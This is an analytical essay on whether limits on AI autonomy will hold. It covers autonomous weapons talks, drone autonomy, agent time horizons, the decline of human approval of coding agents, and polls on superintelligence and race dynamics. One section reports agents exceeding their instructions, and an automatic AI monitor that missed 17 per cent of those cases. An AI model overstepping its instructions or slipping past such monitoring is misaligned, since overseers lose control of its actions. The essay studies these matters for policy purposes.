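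The parties to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a treaty. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

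Supporters could write a treaty without them, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it because they feared Russia. If the strongest rival has not accepted a limit, that rival's neighbours are the most likely to abandon it.

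The war in Ukraine shows how combat can push people out of the decision. Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and both sides jam the signals, often in the last seconds before impact. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack without the pilot's control. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit without autonomous navigation needs five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

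Jamming does not always lead to autonomy, though. Both armies also fly drones that are controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot stays in control to the end. It limits range and can snag or break, so it is only a partial substitute for autonomy. A drone that completes an attack on a target chosen by a person is also still much less autonomous than one that searches for its own targets.

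There are fewer alternatives to automation when decisions must be made quickly. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last five kilometres in 17 seconds, so since 1980 American warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Commanders accept this partly because the guns defend a small area where few other objects move that fast.

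Human approval can also remain compulsory but become too quick to be a meaningful check. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that during the war in Gaza they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target. At that rate, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. The Israeli military denied that the system identified targets by itself and said analysts examined each target independently.

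Suppliers have tried to impose limits as well. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and the dispute went to court. Human control over weapons has so far depended on imperfect technology and on rules that leave much to commanders' discretion. Armies have begun to use autonomy where it offers a clear advantage in battle.

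### How much work general agents can do alone

General-purpose AI agents are the closest test of the autonomy threshold, because one model can do many kinds of work. The evaluation group METR measures them by their *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that an agent is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing.

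In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon, measured largely on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. That rate is a tenfold increase each year. If it continued, agents would be completing tasks nearly seven working weeks long by late 2027, but would still fail at half of them.

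METR found that models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in AI time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally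 hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Limited AI capability is therefore still part of why people remain involved in much real work.

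It is a weaker obstacle in AI research, where the companies that build the agents are also their keenest users. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although weak links such as research judgement could still become one. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

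No law reserves any part of this research for people. Amodei's proposed waiting periods would slow the cycle without doing so either.

### How approval gives way to monitoring

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. They let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong, rather than approving each action. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

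Across the wider range of agents built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Most current use is therefore supervised and low-risk, but the figures come from one company, which used its own model to judge whether a person was involved.

A simple calculation shows when approval stops being worthwhile. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, an error costs L, the user bears a fraction f of that cost, and a check that catches every error costs c. Checking pays as long as

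(1 − p) × f × L > c.

If an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $50, a user who bears the whole loss should keep checking until the agent is right 99 per cent of the time. A user who bears a fifth of the loss should stop at 95 per cent. Checking becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, but stricter liability keeps it worthwhile for longer. In aviation, the loss from an error is so large that even a very small risk can justify a second pilot.

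Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of its requests. If the other 7 per cent were all real errors, users would have caught one error in about every 14 checks, and checking would be worthwhile only if the average error did enough harm to justify the effort of those 14 checks. The company responded with an automatic mode, in which another AI model decides which actions are safe enough to go ahead. In Anthropic's tests, the full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic presented the mode as safer than switching approval off altogether, which many users were already doing. Human approval had been a default setting that no rule required, and its use began to decline as soon as users found it tedious.

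### Whether organisations will set the pace

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital that buys a capable AI agent still has to redesign jobs, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its staff. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's results support this. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

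Companies' behaviour fits this view so far. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set a record on METR's tests, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control. Buyers also have reason to distrust demonstrations. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use one such claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* to stress that independent evaluation is important.

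But slow adoption only delays automation, and Kapoor and his co-authors do not predict that it will stop permanently. Organisations become less cautious with experience, as Claude Code's users have, and new companies can organise themselves around agents from the start. AI companies have little to reorganise before they use a better model in their own research. If they automate that research while hospitals and banks are still running trials, the most autonomous systems will first be used in the few companies whose choices matter most for the threshold. The delay elsewhere would still give governments time to write rules on liability and human approval before whole industries depend on agents that act alone.

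## Surveys of the limits people want and expect

Governments are more likely to limit AI autonomy if voters want them to, and a limit shared by rivals is more likely to last if each side expects the others to keep it. Pollsters have asked Americans what they want and what they expect, and a few surveys cover China. Most of the questions are about very capable AI in general and don't distinguish autonomous systems from other kinds.

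### The poll released with the Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank where Aguirre works, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. FLI also commissioned a poll from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

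Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. *Expert-level AI* meant autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. *Superhuman AI* meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description of expert-level AI combines autonomy, generality and high capability, much as Aguirre's threshold does.

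| Respondent's view | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, by the pollster's classification | 22% | 16% |
| Development should continue under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

The widely quoted figure of 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines the first two answers about superhuman AI, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. More than half of the 64 per cent would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe. Only about one adult in six supported a permanent ban on expert-level AI, the closest match to the autonomy threshold. Most people who wanted a limit therefore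 wanted one that would end if safety research succeeded.

FLI has a stake in the result, and the wording may have encouraged caution. Respondents were told that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also rated possible reasons against development, including human extinction, though they rated benefits such as ending disease too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes the roughly 11 per cent who were content for development to continue under current conditions.

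### Other American polls

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, has no stake in the matter. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the center surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel in late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The match with FLI's 64 per cent is a coincidence, because the questions differ, but the poll shows that FLI's wording did not create the unease.

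People who think AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Opposition is stronger when a question names superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligence and 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

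Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Its summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports that voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Asked about a local data centre, 57 per cent supported a ban if the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent did if the alternative included safeguards. A ban on autonomous agents might also lose much of its support if a government offered to regulate them instead.

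Roussel and colleagues cite polls from 2023 as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control, a key quantity in their model of rival states, is rising. In one, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Later polls do not show a steady rise in concern. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). That question covers all kinds of harm, so fear of losing control may have changed differently.

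### Opinion in China

The Chinese public seems much more favourable to AI than the American public. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. According to the article, though, optimism and fear can look identical from outside in a country that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

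People who are optimistic about AI can also want cooperation on its dangers. China Brief's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* describes a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, yet 61 per cent thought nobody would develop it safely unless China and the United States cooperated. These students are not typical of the Chinese population, though they may one day help run the country.

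Support for cooperation does not necessarily extend to international rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement to limit AI would have to start with China and the United States, the two countries where respondents were least in favour of international regulation.

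Some Chinese experts favour caution. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for slowing down to lay a foundation for safety. His appearance in state media suggests that officials tolerate this view, but not that they share it.

### How much of their own work people would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, and 52 AI experts about what AI agents could already do. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do so completely. The average rating was above the midpoint of a five-point scale for 46.1 per cent of tasks, but for only 17.1 per cent in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was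 to free up time for more valuable work.

The other main question is closer to autonomy. It uses a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

- H1: the AI agent does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

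In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent, and a lower one for the remaining quarter. The experts thought agents could already do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programming and travel agency.

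The survey is weak evidence that workers have a lasting wish to stay involved, because it asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the level of involvement workers desire, but a worker who chose H3 may have doubted that AI could do the job alone, and might choose H1 after using a better system. Of the workers who expressed concerns about AI, 45 per cent mentioned its accuracy or reliability, which better AI would fix, while 16.3 per cent mentioned its lack of human qualities, which better AI might not.

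Developers do not seem to choose tasks according to what workers want. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks their products could do. In 41.0 per cent of the matches, workers had little desire to have the task automated, and start-ups were no more common for tasks that workers wanted to hand over than for other tasks. The ten occupations with the strongest desire for automation accounted for 1.26 per cent of use of Anthropic's chatbot in a sample from around the start of 2025.

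The autonomy of deployed agents has so far been closer to workers' answers, since a person appeared to be involved in most agent actions in Anthropic's later study. But people are withdrawing fastest from programming, where the experts thought they were least needed. Employers also make most decisions about how involved people stay, and a firm that saves wages by removing a person has little reason to ask whether that person wanted to stay involved.

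### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list from that day includes 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The number soon passed 1,200. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

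Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate than others. The signatures are not evidence of what the remaining employees think, since some may have disagreed and others may never have seen the letter or may have feared for their careers.

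The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and they disagree about how to use it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever". Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants a much stricter agreement, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. So the letter is strong evidence that many insiders fear the current pace, but it provides little support for a permanent limit on autonomy.

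### When people expect AI to match top researchers

Many people who want a limit do not expect one. In FLI's poll, 67 per cent thought somebody would develop superhuman AI and 64 per cent opposed developing it at least until it was shown to be safe, so at least 31 per cent must have held both views. Twenty-three per cent thought technical obstacles or governments would prevent its development. About half expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five.

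Forecasters now expect much the same. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, wrote that many experts think an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI progress, is plausible within two years.

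Academic researchers expected this to happen much later. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 of them in 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Events since then support the forecasts of earlier dates, although the AI Futures Project relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI has sped up research at a single company.

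Short timelines leave little time to negotiate a limit. They also weaken the threat of retaliation, because a government that expects the contest to be settled within two years has less reason to care about later rounds.

### How a race can continue when most people oppose it

Pollsters usually ask people which outcome they prefer, but a government's decision to race also depends on what it expects the other country to do. In an assurance game, everyone in both countries could prefer mutual restraint. But if each government has too little confidence that the other will hold back, both cross the limit and end up with the outcome their people opposed.

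Polls would show the same support for a joint limit in a prisoner's dilemma, since both players there also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. To tell the games apart, a pollster would need to ask whether people want their country to hold back if its rival certainly does, and whether they want it to if the rival does not. People would answer yes to the first question only in the assurance game.

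AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that their leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company thinks it can slow down alone. Companies would think the same in an assurance game if each expected the others to continue.

Beliefs about rivals can also bring about the race people fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if it comes to believe a race is under way. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was.

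Public commitments can also lead people to expect more restraint. After the employees' letter appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more optimistic that the world would choose a careful course. Each company could learn from the letter that influential people at its rivals also wanted a way to slow down, but not whether any of them would do so.

### What voters would give up, and who decides

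A few pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution against competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in April 2026 would accept stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Still, 43 per cent of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey said that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important.

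Losing a lead is also abstract, and none of these questions named a sum that the respondent would lose. People might answer differently if a pollster told them how giving up the extra growth in Sytsma's simulations would affect their own incomes. In FLI's poll, 46 per cent of respondents already used AI tools at least once a week, and such use helps to pay for more capable systems, whatever users think of superintelligence.

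Even a sincere preference may not affect how people vote. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten voters called federal AI regulation extremely or very urgent in May 2026. But a voter can call many issues urgent and choose a candidate on only one or two. AP-NORC also found that neither party had a clear advantage on AI: 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. After the November midterm elections, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

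A few politicians and company leaders decide whether to race or hold back, and their views may differ from the public's. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate on pacing development. But state lawmakers cannot negotiate with China, and President Trump, who can, has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Public opposition to superintelligence does not make him think Chinese restraint is any more likely, so it would change his decision only if racing began to hurt him at home more than he expected it to help him abroad.
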